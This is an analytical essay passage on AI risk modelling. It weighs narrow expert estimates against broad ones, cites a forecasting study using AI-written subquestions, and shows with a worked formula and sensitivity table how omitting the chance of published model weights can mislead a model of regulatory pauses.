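SaferAI's models of cyber risk depend on many narrow estimates, such as the chance that a given kind of attacker using AI can carry out a given technique against a given target. In an online exchange in 2026, a critic doubted that combining these estimates was more accurate than describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking how much damage it would do in a year. The critic thought experts answering the broad question would allow for effects the models omit. For example, profitable attacks would attract more attackers, heavy losses would lead companies to improve their defences, and governments might intervene drastically if damage were heading towards very high levels.

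One of SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on the answers more readily. With a broad question, they might each imagine a different scenario. The researcher was less sure that this benefit would remain once the answers were combined, since the models treat their parameters as independent.

The critic did not think easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the modeller has settled that disagreement for them. This is a good objection, because experts might agree on every step of an attack and still differ about whether a government would intervene, which nobody has asked them. But a single estimate of annual damage does not show which safeguard would reduce it, and SaferAI's models are partly meant to explain where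 risk comes from. The researcher hoped to ask both kinds of question in future and use the broad answers to check the narrow ones.

Experiments in other fields give clearer support for asking narrow questions than for multiplying the answers. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a program from 1990 that guided people to identify the trend and seasonal pattern in a series of past figures before they made a forecast. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured judgement and about as good as statistical methods. But a forecaster of AI regulation has very few past decisions to work from.

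Bosse and colleagues tested a method closer to risk modelling. They had AI systems forecast the answers to 500 questions about events in late 2025, many about governments and courts. For each question, an AI system also wrote three to five subquestions, which another system researched and forecast. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Adding the subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132.

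The improvement is modest and not quite certain. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better in 94% of samples. That version also used additional research, some of it done two days later, so the subquestions may not explain all of the improvement. The gain came from better calibration, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, happened closer to 30% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

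The final forecaster also read the answers to the subquestions and made a fresh judgement, rather than combining them with a fixed formula. A risk modeller could do something similar by showing experts the total that their narrow estimates imply and asking whether they believe it. If they don't, either an estimate or the diagram needs to change.

### Getting the diagram wrong

A detailed diagram fixes who can act, what they can do and in what order. If any of these is wrong, better probabilities will not repair it. The earlier example assumed that a regulator's pause always reduces the danger. But suppose the developer may already have published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, and that a pause then achieves nothing. If this happens before the regulator acts with probability w, the risk becomes

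$$0.10-0.07\,d\,r\,(1-w)$$

where d is the share of dangerous systems that produce a warning and r is the share of warnings the regulator acts on. With the original 60% and 30%, the risk is 8.7% if the weights are never public in time, 9.4% if they are public half the time, and 10% if they always are. In the last case, neither better tests nor a stricter regulator makes any difference. A modeller who had left out w could spend months refining d and r without finding this out.

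The options can be wrong too. For example, a yes-or-no pause node has no state for the government's request to OpenAI. Jackson and colleagues warn more generally that nodes allowing only success or failure omit partial success. They also recommend checking whether a network leaves out key variables and regularly reviewing its structure as well as its numbers.

Sensitivity analysis is a partial remedy. The analyst varies each input across a plausible range and sees how far the answer moves. Starting from the original 8.7%, with w at zero, the example gives these results:

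| Input | Range | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is dangerous | 5% to 50% | 2.2% to 22% |
| Share of dangerous systems that produce a warning | 20% to 90% | 9.6% to 8.1% |
| Share of warnings the regulator acts on | 10% to 90% | 9.6% to 6.2% |

With these ranges, uncertainty about the technology affects the total far more than uncertainty about the regulator, so splitting the regulator's decision into a table with 32 rows would do little to narrow the estimate. Varying one input at a time can mislead, though, because the model multiplies the warning and response inputs. The risk is 9.9% with both at the low end of their ranges and 4.3% with both at the high end, a wider range than either produces alone.

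Jackson and colleagues say that an error in a parameter may matter less if changing that parameter barely affects the result. They also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. If they do, the model is at least internally coherent, but it may still be wrong about the world. Sensitivity analysis can vary only what the diagram contains, so it would not have revealed the missing w.

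Comparing rival diagrams can show how much the order of events matters to a decision. In one diagram, the regulator might be able to act before the weights become public, while in another it might not. If both lead to the same policy, the order matters less for that decision, and if they don't, the modeller knows to investigate it next. Jackson and colleagues found emerging agreement among the workshop's participants that the field should expect to use several models. They found no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or influence diagrams suit a given class of AI risk, and they note that results from different kinds of model are hard to compare.

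Combining the rival models into one number is harder. Weather forecasters can weight each model by how well it has predicted, a method called Bayesian model averaging, but models of AI catastrophe have no track record. If the models are weighted equally, adding a second version of one model changes the average without adding evidence. Treating climate scenarios as equally likely has the same problem.

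Jackson and colleagues think that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence in the result. That is reasonable if the models really are different. But if every modeller interviewed the same experts and overlooked the possibility that an AI system's weights might be published, their diagrams could all lead to the same wrong conclusion, that a stricter regulator would reduce the risk.
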